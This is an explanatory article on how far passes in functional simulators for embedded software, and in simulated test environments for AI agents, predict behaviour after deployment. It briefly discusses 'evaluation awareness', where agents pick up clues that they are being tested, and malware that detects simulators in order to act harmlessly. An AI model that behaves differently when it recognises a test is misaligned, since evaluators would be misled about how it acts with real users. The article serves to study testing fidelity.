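# Functional simulators and simulated tests of AI agents: how far they predict behaviour after deployment

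## What simulators do for embedded software and for AI agents

A simulator is a program that imitates another system, so that people can test things before the real system exists or without putting it at risk. Engineers have used simulators for at least half a century to develop embedded software, which runs on a computer inside a device such as a car's brake controller. Developers of AI agents now do something similar. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Before releasing an agent, its developer usually runs it among imitation websites, files, customers or networks. In both fields, someone then has to decide from the simulated results whether to go ahead with the real thing.

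Simulators let embedded software teams start work before a new chip is available. A chip takes years to design and manufacture, and the company that will sell the finished device wants its software ready on the day the chip arrives. If the programmers waited for the first working chip, the device would be delayed while they wrote the software. Colin Walls, in Siemens' *Instruction set simulation* (2020), argues that software teams need access to a new chip as soon as the company has decided to use it, and that a simulator can provide that access. Intel, in its 2023 description of the Simics simulator, lists developing software before the silicon is available as one of the product's two original uses. Simics typically imitates future machines that exist only as designs.

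### How a functional simulator works

Engineers use "target" to mean the real system on which the program will finally run. For an AI agent, the target is the real setting in which it will act. A functional simulator is a program that reproduces what a processor's instructions do, usually without reproducing how long they take. In much of the trade literature it is called an "instruction set simulator". It runs on an ordinary computer, the host, and keeps its own copy of the target's memory and registers (the few small storage cells inside the processor). One register, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction. The simulator fetches the number at that address, decodes it into an instruction, changes the simulated registers and memory as the instruction requires, advances the program counter, and repeats.

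Three instructions for the Intel 8080, a processor from 1974, show how the loop works. The 8080 handles eight bits at a time, so each memory cell holds a whole number from 0 to 255. In this example, the memory contains the numbers 62, 200, 198, 100, 50, 32 and 0, starting at address 0. The program counter and register A, where the 8080 does its arithmetic, both start at 0.

The simulator fetches 62, the 8080's code for "put the next number into A". It then reads 200 from address 1, stores it in its copy of A and moves the program counter to 2.

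There it reads 198, the code for "add the next number to A". The next number is 100 and the sum is 300, which does not fit into eight bits. A real 8080 keeps only 44, which is 300 minus 256, and sets a one-bit carry flag to 1 to record the overflow. The host has wider registers and would hold 300, so the simulator needs code that cuts the sum down to 44 and sets the flag. Without that code, programs will behave differently on the simulator than on the chip. The program counter moves to 4.

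The third code, 50, means "store A at the address that the next two numbers give", with the lower half of the address first. Those numbers are 32 and 0, so the address is 32 + 256 × 0 = 32. The simulator writes 44 into cell 32 and moves the program counter to 7. A real 8080 would now hold the same values in the same places. This simple simulator does not record how long the three instructions would take on a real 8080, which is 7, 7 and 13 clock periods.

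Commercial simulators avoid decoding each instruction every time it runs, which is slow. They translate a stretch of target code into the host's instructions once and reuse the translation whenever the program returns to that stretch. Intel reports that an early version of this technique let a simulated machine run a billion instructions a second in 2004. Electronic Design's *Virtual Platform Exposure Makes Debugging Easier* (2006) adds that a simulator can detect when a program is idling in a loop, which is one reason a simulated machine may run faster than the real one.

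A brake controller's program also reads a wheel-speed sensor, waits for a timer and sends messages over the car's network. A peripheral model is a simulated version of one of these devices. Programs often read a sensor through a memory address. When the program reads that address, the simulator calls the peripheral model, which returns a number. The number is right only to the extent that the engineer who wrote the model understood the sensor.

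### The range of tools, from simulated instructions to the real board

Functional simulation is one of several options, and the others give more detail but are slower, cost more or involve a longer wait. The right-hand column below draws mainly on *Choosing the right platform for embedded software development* (Lasiuk, 2019), a guide from the processor designer Arm that lists the kinds of error each platform can catch.

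| Tool | What it reproduces | Speed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional simulator | The effect of each processor instruction | Fast | Faulty program logic; some faults in the compiler and related tools |
| Whole-system virtual platform | One or more processors together with peripheral models | Fast | Faults in start-up code and drivers; mistakes in handling caches and security settings |
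| Logic simulator | The chip design, signal by signal | Far slower than the real chip | Faults in the chip design; the exact order and timing of signals |
| Prototype in reprogrammable hardware (an FPGA) | The chip design, loaded into a chip whose logic engineers can rearrange | Between a logic simulator and the final chip | Faults in code that depends on other firms' circuit blocks; some driver faults |
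| Real board, and at last the finished device | Nothing: the program runs on physical hardware | Full speed | Timing faults; the remaining driver faults; places where hardware and software expect different things |

According to Intel, current virtual platforms typically contain tens of thousands of simulated objects, and a single simulation may cover hundreds of networked machines. A logic simulator works in finer detail, following the individual signals inside the chip. Electronic Design notes that software developers seldom need that much detail. They need the instructions to have the correct effect and the simulation to run quickly.

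Lasiuk advises developers to start with the cheap tools and leave the final device until late, even if they already have it. Expensive racks of hardware are poorly suited to running thousands of short tests. On a physical board, the cable, the driver, the compiler settings and the program may all be wrong at once, and the engineer can see little of what happens inside. In a simulator, the engineer can see all of it. Electronic Design describes how an engineer can save the complete state of a simulated machine to a file and send it to a colleague, who continues from the same point, or can step the program backwards from a crash to its cause. Developers therefore keep using simulators long after the chip has arrived, and for some debugging simulators are better than the hardware.

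Vendors make stronger claims. Lasiuk states that Arm's processor models are "100% functionally accurate" to the hardware they represent, but gives no measurements. In the same guide, Lasiuk leaves timing faults to be found on the development board, and the last driver faults and hardware-software mismatches to be found on the finished device. This is consistent with the claim, because "functionally" excludes timing and a processor model does not include everything connected to the processor. Intel likewise writes that software runs on its platforms "just as if the physical hardware was used", while describing the simulation as functional, with simplified timing.

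A simulator's fidelity, or how closely it matches its target in the respects that matter to the test, therefore depends on what is being tested. The loop traced above has excellent fidelity for a program that adds up a column of figures, but it may be nearly useless for checking whether a brake program meets its most important requirement, responding within five milliseconds.

### BASIC for a machine its authors did not have

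The best-known success of functional simulation involves the same 8080. The January 1975 issue of *Popular Electronics* presented the Altair 8800, a kit computer built around that chip by MITS, a small company in Albuquerque. Paul Allen and Bill Gates told MITS's founder, Ed Roberts, that they had a version of the programming language BASIC for the Altair. *Bill Gates on Microsoft’s Original Source Code* (TidBITS, 2025) quotes Gates admitting that they had not written one. They also didn't have the chip, so Allen wrote an 8080 simulator on Harvard's PDP-10, a large shared computer, and the two developed and tested their BASIC on that.

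Allen had already simulated the 8080's predecessor, the 8008, for a traffic counter, according to Rich A.'s *MS@45 The PDP 10, Macro 10, and Altair 8800 BASIC*, a computer museum's account. Intel's data sheet described what each instruction did, and Allen wrote PDP-10 routines that did the same things. (The caption to the Computer History Museum's *Paul Allen and Bill Gates* gives the 8008 as the chip on which they debugged BASIC, probably because the second simulator was a revision of the first.) The PDP-10 had spare instruction codes to which programmers could attach their own routines. As a shortcut, Allen used these codes for the simulated instructions, so that the PDP-10's circuits did the fetching and decoding.

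As Rich A. describes it, the shortcut translated the programmers' text into PDP-10 codes for the test, so the real chip would have needed a separate translation into 8080 codes. If the revised simulator kept that design, the exact codes on the tape that went to Albuquerque had never been run before, even in the simulator.

The account closest to a participant's own is *Microsoft*, a page on Allen's official website. It reports that Allen flew to Albuquerque after eight weeks of programming and realised just before landing that he had no bootstrap loader, the short program that brings the rest into memory. He wrote one by hand on a steno pad. At MITS, he typed PRINT 2+2 and the Altair printed 4. *Paul Allen Remembered* (Currie, 2018), a former MITS executive's recollection, also reports a successful demonstration, but dates the flight to a few days after a letter of 2 January 1975, which is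 hard to reconcile with eight weeks of work.

The demonstration worked, but the common claim that the code ran on the real machine the first time is plausible but unconfirmed. Siemens' article makes the claim secondhand, and a reader's comment under the TidBITS article repeats it with the words "or so the story goes". Allen's page, Currie and the passage from Gates don't rule out an earlier failed attempt.

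Even the strongest version of the story is weak evidence about simulators in general, because a BASIC interpreter is well suited to simulation. It needs correct instructions, some memory and a terminal, and has no real-time deadlines. The loader also worked without any simulated test, so a program's success on the target machine is not necessarily due to the simulator. Stronger evidence comes from Rich A.'s report that Microsoft used descendants of Allen's simulator to write products until the end of the 1980s. The company would hardly have done so if the resulting programs kept failing on real machines.

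### The loop of an AI agent, and what a test replaces

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up an order or send money by itself. A surrounding program, often called a scaffold or harness, gives it those abilities. The harness sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools that describes what each one does and which inputs it needs. The model then produces either an ordinary message or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs. When the harness finds a tool call, it runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps.

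An online shop might use an AI agent for customer service. The shop's instructions allow refunds of up to $200 on unopened goods within 30 days, and send larger refunds to a human employee. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle. The model calls the order-lookup tool with her email address and receives a record: order 5193, one kettle, $64, delivered 12 days ago. The date and price are within the rules, but the record doesn't show whether she has opened the box, so the model sends her a question about it. She replies that she hasn't. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and amount, receives the result "accepted", and tells her the money will reach her card within five days. Of the two tool calls, only the refund changed anything in the world.

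That is how the exchange goes in deployment, when the agent does real tasks for real users, with real effects. In a test, the developer replaces nearly everything around the model. The customer becomes a user simulator, a second language model with a short brief such as "You bought a kettle and have not opened it. You want a refund. Give your email address if the agent asks." User simulators do not always follow their briefs, which adds errors to the test. The shop's database becomes a file with a few dozen invented orders. The refund tool changes one entry in that file from "paid" to "refunded" and returns "accepted", but moves no money. A grading program then checks that order 5193 shows a refund of $64 and that every other order is unchanged. The imitation tools, files, websites, users and networks in such a test make up the simulated environment. The test still uses the real model, and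 usually the real harness, instructions and tool descriptions.

Testing an agent this way closely resembles testing embedded software, because in both cases the real system runs in simulated surroundings. The simulated refund tool plays the role of a peripheral model, and like that model, it returns only the responses its author thought to include.

Intel published a data sheet for the 8080, so Allen could check each simulated instruction against it. Someone writing a user simulator has no complete description of customers to check it against, and works from experience, old transcripts or guesswork. An 8080 also gives the same result every time it adds 100 to 200 (44 and a carry), whereas a language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the kettle conversation can go differently on a second run with the same opening. A single pass therefore shows that the agent can handle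 the case, but not how often it will.

An AI agent can also find hints in the text it reads that its surroundings are fake, such as a shop with only thirty orders or a customer whose address ends in "example.com". Test recognition is a model's ability or tendency to tell that it is being evaluated, which the research literature calls "evaluation awareness". Embedded software can detect a simulator too, for instance by checking a clock, but usually only if a programmer has written code to do so.

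Developers with a model already in use can avoid some of the invention because they have production traffic, the conversations and tasks that a released model handles. In resampling, they replay a recorded conversation or task up to some point and have a model, often a newer one, produce the next step afresh, much like restoring a simulated machine from a saved state. In the kettle example, they could replay everything up to the order record and see whether the new model asks about the box or pays at once. The customer's words are real up to that point, but the test quickly becomes less realistic after it, because the recording contains no answer if the new model asks a question that the old one did not.

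### What a pass could mean

Suppose the shop requires that the agent pay each refund exactly once. In the simulated environment, the refund tool always returns a result immediately, and the agent passes. In deployment, the payment company pays the refund but its confirmation gets lost. Because the agent receives no result, it calls the tool again, and the customer is paid twice, for a total of $128. This is a false clearance, which is a pass in simulation followed by a failure of the same requirement on the target. Another example is a brake program that computes the right pressure in every simulated stop but delivers it too late on the real board.

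A fault in the simulator can also make a sound program fail. An engineer may spend days looking for the cause, but this error rarely hurts anybody because it delays the release. False passes are more dangerous, and their number depends on the software being tested as well as the quality of the simulator. If 90 of 100 requirements pass in simulation and 9 of those 90 then fail on the target hardware, one pass in ten was misleading. A less careful team using the same simulator might write software with more hidden faults and get a higher proportion of misleading passes.

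Developers of embedded software have learned from long experience which passes in simulation to distrust. Agent developers have had only a few years to learn this, and what they need to simulate changes as users change. What can either group reasonably expect after deployment from a system that passes in simulation?

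## Where simulated hardware departs from the real chip

A program can pass its tests on a functional simulator that executes every instruction correctly and still fail on the board. The cause is usually something the simulator leaves out or simplifies, and experienced engineers know most of these gaps.

### Timing, and the device that is always ready

Firmware, the software stored permanently in a device, often has to wait for slower hardware. Suppose a brake controller has a pressure sensor that takes two milliseconds per measurement. The processor communicates with the sensor through three memory addresses. Writing a 1 to the control address starts a measurement. The status address contains a ready bit, which the sensor sets to 0 when a measurement starts and to 1 when it ends. The data address holds the latest result.

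Correct firmware writes the 1, reads the status address repeatedly until the ready bit is 1, and then reads the data. Suppose the programmer forgets to include this wait. In the simulator, the sensor is a short routine that runs whenever the program writes to the control address. The routine stores a pressure of 85 bar, sets the ready bit and finishes before the simulator fetches the program's next instruction, so the faulty firmware reads 85 and passes the test.

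A real processor running 100 million instructions a second reads the data address tens of nanoseconds after starting the measurement, but the sensor needs another two milliseconds to finish. On the first measurement after power-up, the firmware gets whatever the data address held at the start, perhaps 0. After that, it gets the previous result each time. If the controller measures every ten milliseconds, its pressure readings are ten milliseconds old. An engineer who tests the board at a steady pressure will see only one wrong number, the first, and may overlook it. The fault becomes dangerous when the driver brakes hard and the pressure changes quickly.

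Firmware that contains the waiting loop can still fail on the board for a related reason. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions, normally assumes that a value in memory stays the same unless the program changes it. If the programmer has not marked the status address as one that hardware can change, the compiler may produce code that reads it once and then keeps testing that copy. The simulated sensor is ready at the first read, so the loop ends immediately. On the board, the first read returns 0, so the copy stays 0 and the program hangs. In the kettle example, the double payment did not appear in simulation for a similar reason, because the simulated refund tool always answered at once.

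Simulators leave out exact timing to run faster. Pulla explains in *Virtual Platforms Driving Software Quality in Pre-Silicon* that virtual platforms like Intel's reach a few hundred million simulated instructions a second only by approximating the hardware's timing. Pulla also cites a 2006 estimate that a simulator reproducing every clock cycle in software would need tens to hundreds of thousands of processors. According to Embedded Computing Design's *Unified system design* (2012), timings from running the firmware directly on a PC are also of no use, because the PC's processor has such a different mix of instructions, and they remain misleading after engineers add models of the peripherals.

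### Interrupts, parallel processors and caches

An interrupt is a signal from a device that makes the processor pause its work, run a short routine called a handler, and then resume. Faults can arise when the handler and the main program use the same piece of memory. Suppose both add 1 to a count of wheel pulses, which stands at 10. On many processors this takes three instructions, which load the number, add 1 and store the result. If the interrupt arrives just after the main program has loaded 10, the handler raises the count to 11. The main program then adds 1 to the 10 it loaded and stores 11 again, so the count is 11 when it should be 12. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on the order in which the two pieces of code access the memory.

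Many simulators cannot reproduce this race. They translate target code one stretch at a time and often check for interrupts only between stretches. If the three instructions belong to the same stretch, a simulated interrupt never comes between them. On the real chip, an interrupt occasionally does. For example, if the vulnerable gap lasts 20 nanoseconds and opens once a millisecond, and 1,000 interrupts a second arrive at random moments, the firmware loses a pulse about every 50 seconds.

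Programs running on separate processors can interfere with each other, but a simulator often runs its simulated processors in turn, each for thousands of instructions, which leaves few moments at which one can disturb another. If it always switches at the same instruction, repeating a test a thousand times covers only one order of events. According to its technical notes, version 2.6 of QEMU, a free and widely used functional simulator, could make full use of only one of the host's processors because its developers had found it hard to imitate indivisible memory operations efficiently. Later versions can run the simulated processors in parallel for many target architectures.

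Leaving caches out of a simulator can also hide firmware bugs. A cache is a small, fast memory in which the processor keeps copies of data from main memory. Simulators often omit it because an instruction that reads a number gets the same number with or without a cache. Some devices, however, read main memory directly. Suppose the firmware replaces the message "all normal" with "brake fault" and orders the network port to send it. On many chips the new message may still be only in the cache, and the port will then send "all normal" unless the firmware first runs an instruction that copies the cached data to main memory. A simulator without caches has only one copy of the message, so the simulated port sends the right one and the test passes even if the programmer left out that instruction. Lasiuk's guide for Arm lists cache mistakes among the faults that a virtual platform can reveal, but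 the platform can reveal them only if it models what the cache contains.

Caches also affect speed. A simulator that allows 10 nanoseconds for every instruction predicts that 300,000 instructions will take three milliseconds. If one instruction in ten needs data that isn't in the cache and waits another 100 nanoseconds for main memory, the brake program takes six milliseconds and misses its five-millisecond deadline.

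On a chip with several processors, memory changes can become visible in a different order than they do in a simulator. Suppose one processor stores a new speed and then sets a flag to 1 to announce it, while another waits for the flag and then reads the speed. Arm's rules allow the second processor to read the old speed after it sees the flag set, unless the programmers insert barrier instructions. A simulator that executes one instruction at a time on a single copy of memory always shows the changes in program order, so missing barriers cause no errors there. Running the simulated processors in parallel may not expose them either, because the x86 processors in most PCs keep ordinary writes in order.

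### Values at power-up

A desktop operating system clears memory before giving it to a program, so the program can't read data left by another. A simulator's simulated memory therefore starts as zeros unless the simulator sets other values. On a real chip, each cell of working memory settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending partly on tiny physical differences between the cells.

Suppose the firmware uses one byte to record whether it has calibrated the pressure sensor, with 0 meaning "not yet", and the programmer forgets to set that byte at start-up. In the simulator the byte is 0, so the firmware calibrates the sensor. On the chip it may have any of 255 other values, all of which make the firmware skip the calibration. The value can differ between boards, so one board may fail every morning while another works.

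Logic simulators, which follow a chip design signal by signal, can represent such uncertainty by giving a signal the value X, meaning unknown, instead of 0 or 1. The simulator still computes a definite output when X cannot affect it, so 0 AND X is 0, while 1 AND X remains X.

This method can still hide faults. In Verilog, a common language for describing chips, an "if" statement whose condition is X takes the "else" branch, as though the condition were 0. Suppose a chip starts in a factory test mode when an uninitialised signal is 1, and in normal operation otherwise. The simulated chip always starts normally, but some real chips will start in test mode.

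X can also cause false alarms. Suppose a circuit outputs *a* when a signal *s* is 1 and *b* when *s* is 0, using gates that calculate (*s* AND *a*) OR ((NOT *s*) AND *b*). If *a* and *b* are both 1, the real output is 1 whatever *s* is. But if *s* is unknown, the simulator gets X for each half of the expression and therefore X for the output. That X can spread through the design and look like a fault that the chip does not have.

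### Devices, manuals and electricity

Engineers usually write a peripheral model and the firmware from the same manual, so if the manual is wrong, both contain the same mistake and the test passes. Suppose that, according to the manual, writing a 1 clears a sensor's error flag, but the real sensor clears it on a 0. The firmware writes a 1 and passes the test against the model, but on the real board the flag stays set after the first error.

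Chip designers publish lists of known departures from the specification, called errata. Arm's *Cortex-A15 MPCore* (2016) is a 74-page list for a processor used in phones and tablets. One entry, added in March 2014, describes a timer register that may return an incorrect value when a program sets it and then reads it back. Another describes cases where the processor may break Arm's rules on the order of memory reads. A model that follows the specification has neither fault, so software that lacks the necessary workaround passes tests on the model.

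Forin and Liu (2009), in *Design and Testing of a CPU Emulator*, dealt with this problem while building an x86 model for a simulator called Giano. Their tool ran its tests on a real processor to get the right answers. The tests revealed several behaviours that the published data sheets omitted or described wrongly.

A functional simulator doesn't model voltages, so it misses electrical effects. When someone presses a real button, the metal contacts may bounce several times within a few milliseconds. A simulated button usually sends one clean press, so firmware that would count five presses on the board counts one in the simulator. The simulator also misses the drop in supply voltage that a starting motor can cause just as the firmware is saving its settings. Electronic Design notes that simulating the chip design can provide electrical analysis.

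Radiation and electrical noise can flip bits in memory. The Cortex-A15 has circuits that correct a single flipped bit, but Arm lists a fault in them. If a double error occurs during such a correction, the processor may corrupt data. To encounter this fault in a simulation, an engineer would have to flip the bits deliberately and use a model that included the fault.

Two chips of the same design can also differ, so even a test on physical hardware covers only the chip tested. In *SiliFuzz*, Google's engineers used functional simulators and related tools to generate a large set of test programs, then ran them on production machines to look for processors that gave different results. About 45% of their findings were new.

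### How often simulated instructions give wrong results

Researchers can measure part of the gap between a simulator and a real processor by running the same instructions on both, a method called differential testing. Researchers in this field usually call functional simulators "emulators". Martignoni, Paleari and colleagues (2009), in *Testing CPU emulators*, applied the method to four emulators of Intel's x86 processors and found defects in all of them. A thesis by one of the team, Fresi Roglia's *Threats on Real, Emulated and Virtualized Intel x86 Machine Code Execution* (2010), gives the full design of the method.

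The team's tool gave the simulated processor and a real Pentium 4 identical registers and memory, then ran a short piece of code on both. It compared the resulting registers, every page of memory that the code had written to, and any error signals that the processor had raised. The team generated about three million test cases, 30% at random and the rest with an algorithm that used the physical processor to find valid instructions. They ran about a tenth of the cases, chosen at random, which took roughly a day.

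| Simulator | Instructions with at least one mismatch | Mismatching test cases | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU 0.9.1 | 405 | 53,926 | Some arithmetic instructions used the wrong memory address |
| Valgrind 3.3.1 | 529 | 59,135 | It rejected valid alternative codes for some instructions |
| Pin 2.5 | 43 | 2,245 | It ran some instructions that the chip blocks with a protection error |
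| BOCHS 2.3.7 | 130 | 4,469 | Some floating-point results differed from the chip's |

Nearly a fifth of the test cases gave a different result on QEMU than on the real chip. The tests deliberately covered rare instructions and odd combinations, so this figure does not estimate how often ordinary programs would fail. More than three quarters of QEMU's mismatches were in the floating-point registers, which many small embedded programs never use. Fresi Roglia points out that typical software uses so little of the instruction set that defects in the rest can go unnoticed for years.

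The team also counted every difference from the Pentium 4 as a defect, even where Intel's manual leaves the behaviour undefined. For example, the manual specifies only some of the bits in the processor's status register after an AND instruction. A program that relies on the other bits is faulty even if it works on one particular chip. The worst defects, however, were serious by any standard, as some byte sequences froze QEMU and others crashed it.

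Follow-up work in the same thesis covered the privileged instructions that operating systems use, and found defects in BOCHS, QEMU, VMware and VirtualBox. VMware and VirtualBox run most code directly on the host's processor, but they must imitate some privileged operations in software.

Paleari sent the group's results to QEMU's developers in 2011. Liguori (2011), in *QEMU testing methodology & results*, replied on the project's mailing list that QEMU's x86 emulation did not aim at perfect fidelity. That is reasonable for a tool used mainly to run ordinary operating systems quickly, but it means that passing a test on QEMU does not prove the chip would behave the same way.

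Researchers have a better source of test cases for Arm processors, because Arm publishes a machine-readable specification. *Examiner* (2022) used it to generate 2,774,649 instruction streams. For each instruction, the generator solved for values that made each condition in the specification true, and for values that made it false. The team ran the streams on three simulators and on four real devices with different versions of the Arm architecture. It found 171,858 streams on which QEMU behaved differently from the real devices, 223,264 for Unicorn and 120,169 for Angr.

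*EXAMINER-PRO* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extended this work. Its streams covered all 1,998 of Arm's instruction encodings, the bit patterns that represent instructions, whereas the same number of random streams would have covered only 54.5%. QEMU's mismatches affected 26.6% of the encodings for ordinary programs and 33.0% for privileged code, which the earlier study had not tested.

One mismatch involved an instruction that stores a register in memory, encoded with a register number that Arm's specification forbids there. A Raspberry Pi 2B rejected it as an illegal instruction, while QEMU didn't check the number, tried to execute the instruction and reported a bad memory access. QEMU's developers have since added the check. Jiang and colleagues found 15 bugs in the three simulators, some of which affected common instructions. They also found two bugs in the real devices they used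 for comparison.

Many of the other mismatches arose where Arm leaves the behaviour to the chip's manufacturer. In those cases no simulator can match every Arm chip, because the chips may differ among themselves. (Malicious programs can use such mismatches to detect a simulator and behave harmlessly in it.)

Both sets of experiments tested only the processor, not the peripheral models, races or power-up values described above. A simulator could therefore pass every such test and still fail to expose the missing wait in the firmware.

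### How far simulated times are from real ones

Some simulators estimate how long a program will take. Stanford's FLASH project offered an unusually good chance to check such estimates, because its researchers spent about six years simulating a multiprocessor computer and then built it. *FLASH vs. (Simulated) FLASH* (Gibson, Kunz and colleagues, 2000) compares runs of four scientific programs on the finished machine with runs on the simulators the researchers had used to design it.

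The first results were poor. With four processors, one simulator's predicted running times were 7% too low for a program called Ocean, 39% too low for a sorting program and 53% too high for a matrix program. One prediction from another configuration was 61% too low.

The team could trace the causes because it had the hardware. One was the translation buffer, a small table in the processor that records where recently used pages of memory are. When the table lacks an entry, the operating system runs 14 instructions to supply it. These took 65 clock cycles on the real chip, but 25 in a simple processor model and 35 in a detailed one. The simplest simulator had no translation buffer. Another cause was that the simple model allowed one cycle for every instruction. The sorting program does many multiplications and divisions, which take longer. When the team added the missing cycles for these, the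 simulated time rose from 71% of the real time to 102%.

Outright bugs had also remained for a long time. In the detailed model, one faulty instruction could halt the simulated processor for about a million cycles. Nobody noticed for months, because the processor then recovered and a million cycles was a small part of a run.

Earlier researchers had tuned the test programs on a simulator that had no translation buffer, so the programs used the real chip's buffer badly. Changing one setting in the sorting program made it 31% faster on a single real processor.

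After the team corrected the simulators against the hardware, the simple processor model came within 5% of the hardware for two of the four programs. The detailed model imitated far more of the processor's internal workings, which made the simulation slower, but it still showed programs running 20% to 30% too fast. It was a generic design that lacked many of the real chip's special cases.

The simulators were better at predicting trends. Engineers often want to know how much faster a program will run on 16 processors than on one, and errors that change both run times by the same proportion cancel out in that ratio. The sorting program ran only 5.3 times as fast on 16 real processors as on one. The simulators that included an operating system predicted this, but the one without an operating system wrongly predicted a good speedup because it placed the program's data in memory better than the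 real operating system did. Gibson and colleagues conclude that a simulator usually gets trends right if it includes the effects that matter to the program, but that it is hard to know which effects those are without real hardware.

Later studies also found large errors. In *Are Cycle Accurate Simulations a Waste of Time?* (2008), Weaver and McKee configured a "cycle-accurate" simulator to match a real MIPS computer as closely as they could. Its estimate of clock cycles per instruction was off by 22.6% on integer programs and 46.4% on floating-point programs.

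Much recent research relies on gem5, a free simulator that models a processor's internal timing. Gutierrez and colleagues used it to model an Arm Cortex-A15 in 2014 and, after improving the model, got average errors of 13% and 17% on two sets of programs. *Hardware-Validated CPU Performance and Energy Modelling* (Walker, Bischoff and colleagues, 2018) tested gem5's models of a Samsung chip that combines fast Cortex-A15 processors with low-power Cortex-A7 ones. The size of the error averaged 25.5% on one well-known set of programs and 40% on a wider selection of 45 workloads. For the Cortex-A15 at 1 GHz, the predicted times were on average 51% too long, and the errors on some individual programs were far larger.

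Walker and colleagues compared two versions of the same gem5 model and found that the average error in execution time went from 51% too long to 10% too short. With a deadline of five milliseconds, the first error would make a program that really takes 4.0 milliseconds appear to take about 6.0, so it would wrongly fail the test. The second would make a program that really takes 5.3 milliseconds appear to take about 4.8, so it would wrongly pass. An update to the simulator could therefore turn a fail into a pass without any change to the firmware.

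These studies mostly used general computing workloads on fairly complex processors. A small controller without caches is easier to time, so the percentages do not apply to every embedded project. But safety engineers care about a system's slowest possible response, and they can infer little about that from a good average.

### How engineers respond

Engineers deal with these gaps partly by testing in stages, from simulators to the finished device, as Lasiuk advises. Embedded Computing Design describes an intermediate step, the evaluation board, which carries the same processor as the final device or a similar one and makes it practical to test time-sensitive code before that device exists. How far to trust the results depends on how closely the board's peripherals resemble the final ones. Prototypes built on reprogrammable chips match the hardware's real timing more closely than a functional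 simulator does, but, as Pulla notes, engineers can see almost nothing of what happens inside them.

They can also make the simulation less forgiving. The following table gives common countermeasures and the checks that still need hardware.

| Gap | Changes to the simulation | Checks that remain for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Give device models delays and vary them | Slowest response under full load |
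| Races | Force interrupts at many different instructions; switch between processors more often | Long runs with all devices active |
| Caches and memory order | Model the cache's contents; search the code for missing barriers | Direct transfers by devices; data shared between processors |
| Power-up values | Fill memory with random values before each run | Starts after the power has been off for some time |
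| Peripheral models | Add known errata and measured behaviour | Every driver with its real device |
| Electrical effects | Add bouncing contacts, flipped bits and sudden resets | Low voltage, heat, cold and electrical noise |

For the pressure sensor, an engineer could run the firmware with delays of zero, two and five milliseconds, and then with a sensor that never becomes ready. In the two-millisecond run, the first reading is wrong, which exposes the missing wait. The simulator does not need accurate timing for this, because it can set the ready bit after 200,000 simulated instructions. The last run shows that even the "correct" firmware would wait for ever if the sensor broke. On a real board, the engineer would need a broken sensor to see that.

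Another response is to run the same tests on the model and the hardware throughout a project. Forin and Liu's team first tested their processor model after developing it, and later tested it as they wrote it. In *Fast PokeEMU*, Yan and McCamant (2018) worked on combining many small instruction tests so that they run faster. They argue that developers would ideally repeat such tests every night or after each change to the simulator.

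Once the real chip exists, engineers can measure it and correct the simulator. On the FLASH machine, a local memory read took 587 nanoseconds. The simulator gave 510 before correction and 615 afterwards, so the error fell from 13% to 5%. Such corrections apply to the hardware the engineers measured, and the gem5 results show that a simulator update can undo them. Walker and colleagues therefore released a tool that automates the comparison with a real board.

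DO-178C, a 2011 standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, allows developers to use simulators. Under the standard, they should still run selected tests on the target computer with its hardware and software integrated, because some errors appear only there. Examples in the standard include incorrect interrupt handling, missed time limits and wrong responses to power supply disturbances. Developers should also consider how the simulator differs from the target computer, what errors those differences could hide, and how else to find them.

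ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, likewise permits developers to test individual pieces of software away from the target, but they must then analyse the differences between the test and target environments and use that analysis to specify further tests on the target. Testing of the complete software aims to show that it meets its safety requirements in the target environment. One recommended method is a hardware-in-the-loop bench, where the real controller runs the real software while a computer simulates the car around it. This avoids errors from simulating the processor, but the sensor signals still come from a model of the car. The standard also lists tests in networks of real control units and in complete vehicles.

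## When a pass in simulation carries over: the theory

Engineers rely on functional simulators despite these gaps because the gaps cannot matter when four conditions hold. A simulated test of an AI agent usually does not meet several of these conditions.

### The carry-over argument

Suppose a program's behaviour depends only on what the processor's written specification defines, and the simulator and the chip both follow that specification. Suppose also that they start with the same register and memory contents and receive the same inputs. Whenever the two are in the same state, they fetch the same instruction, and because the specification defines its effect, they are in the same state after it too. They therefore match after every instruction, so if the program meets a requirement in simulation, it also meets it on the chip.

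By this argument, engineers who check each instruction in the simulator against the chip do not have to check every program that uses those instructions separately. For example, the 8080's instruction for adding a number to register A has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so an engineer could check them all.

Each fault in the previous section breaks one of the conditions. The missing wait matters only because of timing, which the instruction specification doesn't cover. QEMU and the Cortex-A15 both depart from Arm's specification in places, and the firmware that skipped its calibration started with different memory contents on the chip than in the simulator. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) states the general principle that if two systems satisfy the same specifications, the results of analysing one carry over to the other.

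### The same conditions for an AI agent

An AI agent's harness is ordinary software, so the argument applies to it. The argument is harder to apply to the world around the agent, which has no written specification. A payment company may publish the inputs and outputs of its refund service, but it probably doesn't publish how often a confirmation gets lost.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a classification from robotics to describe how a simulated environment can differ from the real one. Applied to the shop's refund agent, it gives four kinds of difference:

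- **Observation:** real customers make typing errors or write in Chinese, while the simulated ones write clean English.
- **Action:** the real system offers several refund tools with similar names, while the test offers one.
- **Transition:** real tools time out, return half an answer or refuse because of too many requests, while simulated tools return clean results.
- **Reward:** the grader checks only that the refund is correct, while the shop also cares how long it took and what it cost.

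Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with figures from an earlier study of tool calls. When the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in Chinese words where the tool accepted only English ones. A test with only English-speaking customers would have missed these errors. Liu and colleagues expect the mismatch to often be most severe in transitions, but their paper is a research agenda and does not measure it.

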